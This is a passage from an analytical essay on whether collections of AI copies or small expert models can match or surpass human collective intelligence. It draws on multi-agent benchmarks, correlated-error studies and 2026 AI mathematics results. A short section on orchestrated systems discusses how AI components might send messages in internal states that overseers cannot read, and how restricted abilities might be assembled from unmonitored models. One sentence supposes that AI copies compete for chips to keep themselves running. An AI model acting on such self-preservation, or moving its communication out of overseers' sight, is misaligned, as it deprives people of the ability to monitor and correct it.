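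The model overestimates groups in one way, by assuming that people think independently and can recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator first took for a mistake. If someone on a committee had suggested it, the others might well have voted it down. But the model also underestimates groups, because it leaves out people's ability to build on each other's ideas as well as choose between them, which is how most real inventions have come about.

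Much of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Weyl uses it for any system that can do what individuals can't, and by that standard he's clearly right. Google DeepMind's definition requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a large corporation, on virtually any task. Corporations show that people can combine their efforts well enough to build rockets and run power grids, but they don't show how people would do against something much better than a corporation.

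### The one-time gain argument

If communication explains so much of humanity's success, AIs might gain even more from it, because they can copy what they know exactly. Yudkowsky sets out an argument against this, then rejects it. According to that argument, humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are many more humans and they can talk to each other. The more of the difference numbers and communication explain, the less better brains can explain. And if the big gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, humanity has already had that gain and it can't be repeated.

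He illustrates this with groups that accumulate different fractions of their members' thinking. A thousand individuals who share 1 percent of their thinking might beat a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything might lose to a hundred million who share 1 percent.

Suppose a group's output is its size times a bonus for sharing. For the thousand to beat the hundred million non-sharers, the first 1 percent of sharing must multiply output by more than 100,000. For the thousand perfect sharers to lose to the hundred million who share a little, the remaining 99 percent must multiply output by less than 100,000, so a later gain of either a factor of two or a factor of 10,000 would fit the argument.

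The difference affects how many AI copies it would take to match human science. If perfect sharing multiplied output by 100, it would take 120,000 copies, each as good as a human researcher, to match the world's 12 million researchers. If it only doubled output, it would take six million. Chan and colleagues' central estimate was that OpenAI alone could run 20 million, so on that estimate AI might match the researchers without a large gain from sharing.

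Yudkowsky also argues from history that the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing or speech had, which would be surprising if the first step brought most of the benefit. This is suggestive, but about three centuries separate the first European printing presses from the Industrial Revolution, and a lot else changed in between. He acknowledges that growth records alone can't settle the question.

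A related argument is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality and can now understand anything that any mind could. Greg Egan imagines a theorem to this effect in his novel *Schild's Ladder*. Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. Someone could in principle work through a simulation of von Neumann's brain with pencil and paper without understanding the mathematics the simulated von Neumann was doing.

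His general reply is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all the important thresholds. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that better sharing is one of the large gains still to come. Someone would have to test whether AI copies that share what they know achieve more together than people do.

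## Whether many AI copies combine better than many people

Poor teamwork among people gives AI an advantage only if copies of an AI work together better than people do. If a million copies of a model waste as much effort as a million people, then AIs of human ability will have to be as numerous as people to achieve the same results.

In an old exchange on an internet forum, one commenter argued that making an AI smarter than all humans combined would be much harder than making one smarter than a single human, which pushes the danger further into the future. Another replied that anyone who has one such AI can have many, and that if adding humans improves results so much, adding AIs should improve them just as much. A later commenter questioned this, arguing that differences between people cause conflict but also let a group achieve more than its members could separately, while identical AIs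 might have little to add to one another.

The reply implies only that the AIs would equal people. Even that would be significant, since the world's AI chips could run something like a billion researcher-equivalents. To do better than people, the copies need abilities that people lack.

### What copies can do that people can't

Copying a trained AI model is routine in 2026, and each copy has the original's skills without further training. But a skill the original lacks is missing from every copy until someone trains the model again.

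Engineers can also transfer a half-finished analysis from one copy of a language model to another, because the model's working notes are data. Yudkowsky complained that Kasparov's opponents couldn't do this between brains. If engineers load the same notes into a hundred copies, all hundred continue from the same point. Merging the hundred lines of thought afterward is much harder. Usually each copy has to write up what it found for another copy to read.

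AI copies can so far only partly share what they learn. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is working, so anything a copy learns on the job goes into its notes or into files that other copies can read. Developers can also train the next version on records of many copies' work, which passes the lessons on to every copy at once. One forum commenter imagined a single AI doctor for the whole British health service, which would gain about three centuries of experience a day. Today's models would have to be retrained to learn from all that experience. Until then, copies on a shared job can form different pictures of their surroundings. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that agents' pictures overlapped by only 34 percent after ten interactions.

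Ngo points out in *AGIs as collectives* that AIs could send each other data at an arbitrarily high rate, but today's agents mostly exchange text, as people do. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. The model picks it using an internal state of perhaps 7,000 numbers, or more than 100,000 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that state is probably redundant, and another copy would need training to use it.

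AI already gains an advantage from working quickly through long chains of steps. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that an OpenAI model used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens for each of several hundred results it produced this autumn. Even the low figure is about 750,000 words, which would take a person months just to write. The computation was equivalent to about three hours of work by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. This speed helps most in fields such as mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment.

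It's unclear whether copies of an AI have conflicting interests. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they probably share goals such as proving a theorem. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they may compete for the same chip. Copies also work for different customers, who can be on opposite sides of a negotiation. Ngo thinks members of a collective may have different goals, which would make the collective less goal-directed than a single AI of equal ability. Some people expect AIs to deal with conflicting goals by reading each other's code, but an AI would still have to check that the code it was shown is the code that is running.

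Ngo also sees a trade-off between one large mind and many small ones. The parts of a collective work together less well than the parts of a single mind, but a collective can redesign its own organisation, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. If a developer trains a single model and then copies it, the copies have never practised working together. Some of the weaknesses of today's AI teams may therefore disappear with better training, though training models as a group is difficult because it's hard to tell which member was responsible for a success.

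### Teams of agents against a single agent

Researchers have tested small teams of AI agents, which are language models that take an action such as searching the web, read the result and decide what to do next. A fair test must give a single agent as much computation as the whole team, so Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT allowed both the same total number of steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

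The experiments tested four ways to organise a team of AI agents. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, they had a leader and some direct contact with each other.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst team design |
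|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's success rate and average −0.3 percent across all tasks and designs. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily into separate parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations.

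Planning in the computer game Minecraft doesn't split this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up steps the team needed for thinking.

Mistakes also spread through teams. The paper reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a lead agent that checked the work. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by only about 10 to 30 percent.

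Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This rule is rough because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in performance. It suggests that today's stronger models gain less from working in teams on these tasks than the 2025 models did. A team could still help on harder tasks, where one agent usually fails.

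Many earlier reports of successful AI teams relied on unfair comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat an agent that answered only once. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times, usually with a vote to pick the final answer. Against single agents with several tries or a matching budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average.

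One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that discussion can make a group of AI agents less accurate. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a simple vote among five agents was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the five agents debated, they were right only 71.5 percent of the time. The debate took more computation than the vote and lost about 40 percent of the vote's gain over a single answer.

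### When talking helps

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose one agent has all the relevant information, and a team passes around messages based on that information. The messages can't contain anything about the answer that the original information lacked, and they may leave something out. An ideal reasoner with the full information will therefore do at least as well as one who sees only the messages.

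Unlike ideal reasoners, real models overlook things in long documents, so a team that filters the material can do better than one agent that reads all of it badly. Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, and gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The margins were often narrow. With 500 thinking tokens, for example, one agent averaged 39.0 percent and debating agents 38.0 percent.

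Agents can learn more by talking when they start with different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example that amounts to three random coin tosses. Each of three agents sees one toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two agents who share what they saw still know nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out.

Agents don't always combine their evidence successfully. In one of the paper's own experiments, each agent received only some of the clues needed to choose among four options. The agents who debated beat a group that used less computation and didn't talk, but they did worse than random guessing and worse than agents who received irrelevant messages.

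Even without new evidence, debate can change how many agents are right. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents start out right, one round changes that fraction by:

change = (1 − p)a − pb

Debate therefore helps only if p is below a/(a + b). If a is 20 percent and b is 10 percent, the threshold is two-thirds. A group that starts at 50 percent rises to 55 percent, while a group that starts at 80 percent falls to 76 percent. The model is crude, since it assumes agents are equally persuasive no matter how many of them agree. But it shows why discussion might help weak agents and hurt strong ones.

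The cost of talking also grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose K agents answer a question over T rounds, and in every round after the first each agent reads everyone else's last message. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts by single agents would cost the same:

equivalent attempts = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the question. If r is 0.5, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts, or four per agent. Two rounds among a thousand agents use as many as about 500,000 attempts, or 500 per agent. Large groups of AIs will therefore need managers, summaries and rules about who talks to whom, as large groups of people do. Wider channels would make each message easier to send, but the recipient would still have to process it.

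### Longer thinking or more copies

All these experiments compare two ways to use the same amount of computation, so they don't quite measure λ. A team of four agents that loses to one agent with four times the usual thinking time might still beat one agent with the usual amount.

An AI developer can use extra computation for either a longer run or more copies, depending on which works better for the task. Human organisations don't have this choice, because nobody can give one researcher the thinking time of a thousand. A company that wants more research has to hire more people and accept the process loss that comes with combining their work. So the poor results of AI teams do little to restore humanity's lead as long as a single agent can make good use of more computation. They will matter more where longer runs stop helping, because developers can then use extra chips only to run more copies.

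The experiments also don't compare human and AI teams of increasing size on the same task, which is the evidence that the reply to the total-brainpower argument needs most. Kim, Gu and colleagues used no more than four agents per team, so their results don't support predictions about what a million copies could do.

### How often models make the same mistake

Correlated errors are a bigger problem for machines than for people, at least on the tasks researchers have measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a separate set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

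Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies, so consulting several of the best models may not provide independent opinions.

The same problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the effective-number formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. A large human crowd with typical correlations would be equivalent to between three and ten.

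Part of that gap may come from the type of question. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by a lot in the same direction. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions. But even if the true gap is much smaller, combining these models' estimates doesn't work better than combining people's.

High correlation between agents' errors also affects the choice between longer runs and more copies, which *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls scaling up and scaling out. In a simple version of the problem, the strength of an agent's signal grows as its computation to the power β. Splitting a fixed amount of computation among n agents divides each one's signal by n^β, while averaging n independent answers divides the noise by √n, so splitting helps only if β is below 0.5. If the errors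 have a correlation of 0.77, splitting the computation between two agents improves the result only if β is below about 0.09, a value so low that extra computation hardly helps a single agent.

Correlated errors do much less harm when somebody can recognise the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, since 15 models can cover several options, but someone able to check the answers could still have done far better with the group than with its best model.

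Copies of a single model don't always make the same mistakes. Developers usually add some randomness to how a model picks its words, so two copies can reason differently about the same question. In Choi and colleagues' data, voting on five answers instead of taking one raised accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, which would be impossible if all five were always wrong on the same questions.

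### A billion Einsteins

Randomness may not be enough if all the copies share the same blind spot. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* warned that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". If one copy thinks a line of research isn't worth pursuing, every other copy is likely to think so too. The commenter also expected copies to duplicate each other's work. Copies given a research question would divide up the search results, follow the interesting references and end up reading the same papers.

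A developer can try to reduce duplicated work and shared blind spots among AI copies by giving them different instructions, sources or starting ideas. Duplication is fairly easy to reduce, since a lead agent can keep a list of who is doing what. Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because whoever writes the list has to think of the neglected idea, and a copy writing the list may have the same blind spot. Human scientists also tend to work on the same few ideas, but their educations and ambitions are more varied.

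Petter Holme, a network scientist, raises a more general doubt in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a post from March replying to an essay in *Science* by James Evans, who worked on the studies of large teams and crowded fields, and several colleagues. Holme disputes the argument that interacting AI agents will become collectively superintelligent because humans together can solve problems that no individual can. He objects that groups can also be collectively stupid, and he cites the diminishing returns in academic science as one sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge and now roughly balances collective stupidity. AIs that learned from us might then get stuck at about the same place.

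Holme doesn't claim to know that this is true, and the diminishing returns in science may only mean that the problems got harder. His advice is better, because he thinks people should stop basing arguments on analogies with human society, which groups of AI agents don't have to resemble. This also counts against assuming that AIs will suffer the same process losses as people.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

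AI systems may already have passed the point where Holme worried they would stop, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. It took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

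On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more groups of results, from about 4,000 problems it had given the model. It presented 63 percent of them as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. Nearly all came from one agent that received one prompt, so few involved teamwork.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, possibly about as much as the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI may therefore have spent similar amounts on hundreds of lesser results and on one of the most famous results in mathematics.

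When each copy works on its own problem, the copies don't need to combine their work. Twice as many copies can attempt twice as many problems, so λ is close to 1 until the suitable problems run out. We can't infer λ for the Navier–Stokes swarm because we don't know whether one agent with the same computation would have succeeded.

Another test came from the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on random data. Scott Aaronson first presented it in a 2008 lecture. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026), a system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it on the third day of a run, using instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step.

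The AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture is impressive evidence of what concentrated effort can achieve. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that some experts and graduate students had organised their whole research programmes around the conjecture. They also had to eat, sleep and teach, while the AI system could work on it around the clock. But only a tiny fraction of humanity ever tried to prove it, so the result doesn't show that the system could outthink eight billion people who were all trying.

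This success also doesn't show that the instances worked well as a team. Aaronson doesn't know how much the company's research system contributed and how much the model did. A single strong model working for three days might have found the same proof, or the system might have needed many instances to check and extend each other's ideas. In the formula from earlier, results can come from higher quality, more effort or a higher λ, and we can't tell which from a single success.

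OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced the result on 26 October. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

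The same announcement included a result that is relevant to the billion Einsteins. Computer scientists widely believed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a basic problem in logic can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. Hundreds of papers relied on it, and OpenAI's models proved it false even though they were presumably trained on many of those papers. Copies of a model can therefore disprove an assumption that almost everyone in their training data shared, though we can't know how many other good ideas all the copies missed.

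All these systems built on human work. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture extends results by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The researcher David Turturean built the system, chose the problem and checked the results. People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that, for the computer science and physics results, OpenAI asked groups of experts to make sure that the people whose ideas the models used get credit.

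We shouldn't compare three days of machine work with 18 years of human work as if both had started from nothing. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture given more years. But the mathematicians who hadn't yet found a proof could read the same earlier papers, so those papers gave the machines no special advantage over them.

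## Whether a collection of small expert models stays limited

This autumn's results in mathematics came from very capable general models. AI could instead spread as millions of small expert models, each trained for one job such as reading X-rays or checking contracts. Together they might use an enormous amount of computation and still fail to solve a problem that is too hard for each of them alone, just as a crowd of average physicists might never have found general relativity.

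People conclude from this that AI made of small experts is safer than one powerful model. They also conclude that large machine totals mean little, so it wouldn't matter much if the world's AI chips overtook the world's brains. The second conclusion would give the total-brainpower argument a new defence once premise 3 fails.

Only the conclusion about totals depends on the collection's abilities having a limit. A model that can only find flaws in software is very limited, but someone could use it to do a lot of damage. And a collection without such a limit might be safer than a single model of the same ability, if people can monitor what its parts send to one another.

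### Routers, ensembles, mixtures and tools

People describe four quite different systems as teams of experts, and the argument that such a team stays limited applies much better to some of them than to others.

A router is a program that reads each request and sends it to whichever model seems most likely to answer it well. The other models do no work on that request. A company might route a tax question to a model trained on tax law and a coding question to a model trained on code.

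An ensemble runs all its members on the same question and combines their answers, usually by a vote or an average. An ensemble of five therefore takes about five times as much computation as one member.

A mixture-of-experts network is one model, not a committee of separate models. Its layers contain many small blocks of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), called "experts". For each piece of text, a small part of the network picks a few blocks, adds their outputs together and passes the result to the next layer, which picks again. Developers train the blocks and the picking mechanism together, and a block need not correspond to a subject like law or chemistry. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the writer Gwern Branwen doubted that sending work to separate sub-models was the right design. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that it wasn't, and that newer networks combine a core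 that is always active with many tiny experts, sometimes as small as a single artificial neuron.

In the remaining arrangement, a general model reads the whole problem, breaks it up and calls on specialist tools as needed. A tool can be a database, an ordinary program or a small expert model. The general model then uses the results to decide what to do next.

The ceiling argument applies to routers and ensembles. It doesn't apply to a mixture-of-experts network, whose parts exchange intermediate results without converting them to text. It applies to a general model with tools only if the model is too weak to work out how the tools' outputs fit together.

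### A problem that needs two fields at once

Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate materials for coating a hip implant. Ten of them resist corrosion, ten are harmless to living tissue, and only one has both properties. A chemistry model can pick out the ten that resist corrosion, and a biology model can pick out the ten that are harmless, but neither can assess the other property.

A router has to send the question to either the chemistry model or the biology model. Each model will choose among ten materials that it rates equally, so each has a 10 percent chance of being right. Asking both and flipping a coin when they disagree also gives 10 percent. Adding a thousand more chemistry models wouldn't help, because they would all be choosing from the same ten materials.

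Together, though, the two models have all the necessary knowledge. The router fails because neither model has all of it, and a simple change in organisation fixes this. If both models send their lists to a coordinator that only looks for a material on both, the coordinator will find the answer every time.

The example becomes much harder if the one material on both lists is stable in salt water and harmless when fresh, but an enzyme in the body slowly breaks it down into a poison. The chemistry model tested for corrosion and the biology model tested the intact material, so both lists are correct and the patient still gets hurt. To prevent this, somebody has to know enough about both fields to check for something that neither model would test. Problems like this, which are missed because they fall between fields, are the best reason to expect a limit on what a collection of small expert models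 can do.

Voting is also limited, because it can only select an answer that some member has proposed. Averaging is a partial exception, since errors in numerical estimates can cancel, but it doesn't work for answers such as proofs.

### Knowing which expert to believe

Even if some member has the right answer, the collection needs a way to find it. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of routing each question to a model on a large set of tests. One of its two pools contained 20 models of about seven billion parameters each, with different strengths in mathematics, code and other subjects. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), which collects the benchmark's averages, the best single model scored 68.0 percent and the best router 71.9 percent. A perfect router, which picked a model with the right answer whenever any model in the pool had it, would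 have scored 91.6 percent.

Using the best model for each test would have scored 73.1 percent, so the routers had learned little beyond which model was good at which subject. They did worst on questions that few models could answer. When at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. A patient with an unusual disease has a similar problem if only three doctors in the city would recognise it.

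*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that they all levelled off at about the same accuracy, well below that of a perfect router. More training data and larger networks helped only a little. The paper's explanation is that a router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them has tried, and a question's difficulty often becomes clear only during an attempt.

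However, letting all the models try first doesn't solve the problem. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) collected answers from seven small models and tried many ways to choose among them, including voting, trusting the model with the best record and trusting the model whose answers were most consistent.

| Test | At least one model right | Best method of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 97.6% | 91.7% |
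| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| Broad multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 84.2% | 64.0% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 78.5% | 43.3% |

Most of the gap on hard science may come from lucky guesses rather than wasted knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so if seven models guessed independently, at least one would pick the right answer 87 percent of the time. The six-point gap in competition mathematics is better evidence of wasted knowledge, because those questions require a written answer that is hard to guess.

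Adding models made it more likely that one of them was right, but the accuracy of the final choice usually peaked at three or four models. After that, further models introduced wrong answers faster than the selection method could filter them out. Pooling may also help less once the pool includes strong models. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that a pool with current reasoning models could improve on its best member by at most 1.27 percentage points.

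### Drexler's case for orchestrated specialists

Eric Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, argues that collections of specialists will surpass single large models. Drexler is an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, and in 2019 he proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many coordinated AI services. He first points out that a model with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much training text, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation. Training one model of 500 billion parameters therefore takes about as much computation as training 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of five billion.

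The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total, and each would take about a tenth as much computation to run. But they would need ten times as much text in total for each to learn something different. Drexler says this arithmetic covers only computation. Somebody also has to find good training data for each specialty and check the results, and the people qualified to do so work in hospitals and engineering departments rather than AI companies. He expects AI assistants to take over much of this work.

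He answers the boundary problem by treating generality as a specialty of its own. A large model would keep track of the context, choose the questions and combine the answers, while smaller models would supply specialist knowledge. In the implant example, the coordinator would have to come up with the enzyme, but it wouldn't need expertise in the chemistry of every coating.

There is good evidence that small models can be excellent at specific jobs. Researchers at Amazon Web Services trained a model of only 350 million parameters to use software tools, and it passed 78 percent of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 26 percent for an agent based on ChatGPT. At NVIDIA, a model of eight billion parameters did better than one of 340 billion at judging the severity of problems in code. But it had learned from the outputs of GPT-4, and many other small expert models also depend on a large general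 model for their training. These results don't test the limits of a collection of small models, because each model worked alone on the task it had trained for.

Biomni, a system from Stanford and several partners, comes closer to what Drexler describes. It gives a general language model access to 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *Biomni*, 2025). The model picks the resources that seem relevant, writes a plan, and carries it out by writing code that can pass one tool's output to the next. In eight kinds of research task, such as diagnosing rare diseases and finding new uses for drugs, a typical run took 6 to 24 steps.

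Biomni correctly answered 74.4 percent of questions that required searching biological databases, about the same as human experts. A similar coding agent without Biomni's tools and planning answered 40.8 percent correctly. Across the eight research tasks, Biomni scored on average 43 percent higher than the coding agent and about five times as high as the same kind of language model working alone.

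So a general model with specialist tools can do far more than the model alone. But most of Biomni's tools are ordinary software, and everything passes through one general model, so its success is weak evidence about a collection in which every member is small and narrow. Biomni can also miss things that a person would notice. When a researcher gave it data from wearable sensors, it reported that people's temperature rose after meals by 2.19°C on average and by 15.56°C in one case. No living person's core temperature could rise by 15.56°C, so the sensor was probably measuring something else. Biomni's makers want a scientist to check its work, according to the medical site epocrates, which reported on the system's publication in *Science* in July 2026.

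### Is such a system safer?

Drexler also thinks orchestrated systems would be safer. Developers could isolate a dangerous ability in one component and restrict access to it, people could monitor what the components send each other, and models from different companies could check each other's work. His two views are consistent because he attributes the safety to people being able to see and control the parts, which doesn't require the system to be weak.

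He raises serious problems with this himself. Harmless components can become dangerous when combined in new ways, and a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct an enormous amount of AI labour. Limits on the computation used to train a model would also be less effective if someone could assemble the same abilities from small models that regulators weren't monitoring.

Another difficulty is his forecast that models will stop exchanging text and start exchanging their internal numerical states. They would then lose less information at the boundaries between fields, but people would find their exchanges much harder to read. The change that does most to remove the limit on what the collection can do would therefore weaken one of the main reasons to think it is safe.

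### Small collections against one larger model

A fair test of whether a collection of small models stays limited compares it with a single larger model using a similar amount of computation. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They ran the small model many times and combined the results through votes, debates and several rounds of rewriting. No arrangement reached 53 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The large model scored 64.3 percent in a single attempt, which used less computation than the most elaborate arrangements of the small model.

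They also tried mixing the sizes. Some models proposed answers and another combined them into a final one.

| Models that proposed answers | Model that combined them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 51.2% |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 52.9% |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 69.6% |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 71.4% |

In this experiment, a strong coordinator could do very little with weak proposals. The small models were all copies of one model that knew less than the coordinator about almost every subject, so none of them was an expert. The result is therefore evidence against using small models to save money, but weaker evidence against Drexler's plan, in which the specialists would know things the coordinator doesn't.

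A more recent experiment favours the collection. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *Diversity over Scale*, combined five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different developer, to improve programs for 22 machine-learning competitions. In each round, all five models rewrote the best program so far, and an automatic test scored the results. If a new program beat the old one, all five models started from it in the next round. The models could also see a list of recent crashes, so that they could avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

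| Competitor | Share of the starting error it removed | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Best of the five alone (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | $1.90 |

The five small models beat the 70-billion-parameter model in 19 of 21 competitions. A full run of the group cost more than twice as much, but the group usually matched the larger model's final score after spending about ten cents. The group also did better than its own best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, in 13 of 20 competitions, but that could easily happen by chance.

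The same models then tried to speed up a short program that took 147,734 steps to run. Working alone, none of the five saved more than ten steps. Together they removed 11.1 percent of the steps in one version of the task and 8.3 percent in another. The group had five times as many attempts as any single member, and with only one run of each kind, luck could have played a large part. Building on each other's work could also have helped. In the competitions, 59 percent of the improvements built on a program that a different model had written.

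The group didn't have to decide which expert to believe, because the automatic test showed which answer was better. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar success on a test of following instructions, where a judge model pointed out violations and sent the answers back for correction. A group of small models beat the best single model by 5.8 percentage points, and cost less than a large model although it wrote more text. Groups of models, like groups of people, benefit greatly from a reliable way to recognise a better answer. It is much easier to tell which program is faster than which implant is safer in the long term.

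The 122-billion-parameter model in the comparison is a mixture-of-experts network that uses only about 10 billion parameters for each piece of text. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per word as one of the small models but stores much more knowledge. It beat the group in 16 of 21 competitions. Training many parts together as one model may be a better way to get the benefits of specialisation than connecting separate models afterwards.

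### Errors that the members share

Ensembles may become more competitive as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Khang Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable error in predicting text into the part that averaging several models removes and the part that remains because the models share it. An ensemble beats one larger model only if averaging removes more error than the extra size would.

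Both the error that averaging can remove and the error the models share shrink as the models get bigger, but the shared error shrinks faster. At the rates estimated for Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size leaves 76 percent of the error that averaging can remove and 53 percent of the shared error. Averaging can therefore remove a growing fraction of the remaining error, and at some size an ensemble should beat a single model that costs the same to train. Most of the ensembles tested hadn't reached that size and did worse than the larger model.

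Scarce training data also favours ensembles. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated the best results that developers could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. One ever-larger model would approach an error of 3.43 on the paper's scale, while an ever-larger number of models with 300 million parameters each would approach 3.34. Three of the small models combined did better than 3.43. Small models together thus passed a limit that a single model couldn't, although they were all learning the same thing and averaged their predictions for every word.

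Small experts may share more errors than these ensembles do, because developers often make them by further training copies of one base model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models which share the first half of their training lose about 63 percent of the useful disagreement that separately trained models have, and those which share the first 90 percent lose about 82 percent. Training the copies on different subjects would make them differ more than this, but a mistake in the base model could still appear in every expert.

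### Proteins designed by a general model

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that general and specialist models had done different parts of one job, protein design. To design a protein, biologists choose a three-dimensional shape that will do what they want, then find a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. They have relied on a separate specialised model for each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how general models took over much of the work, using only reasoning and code.

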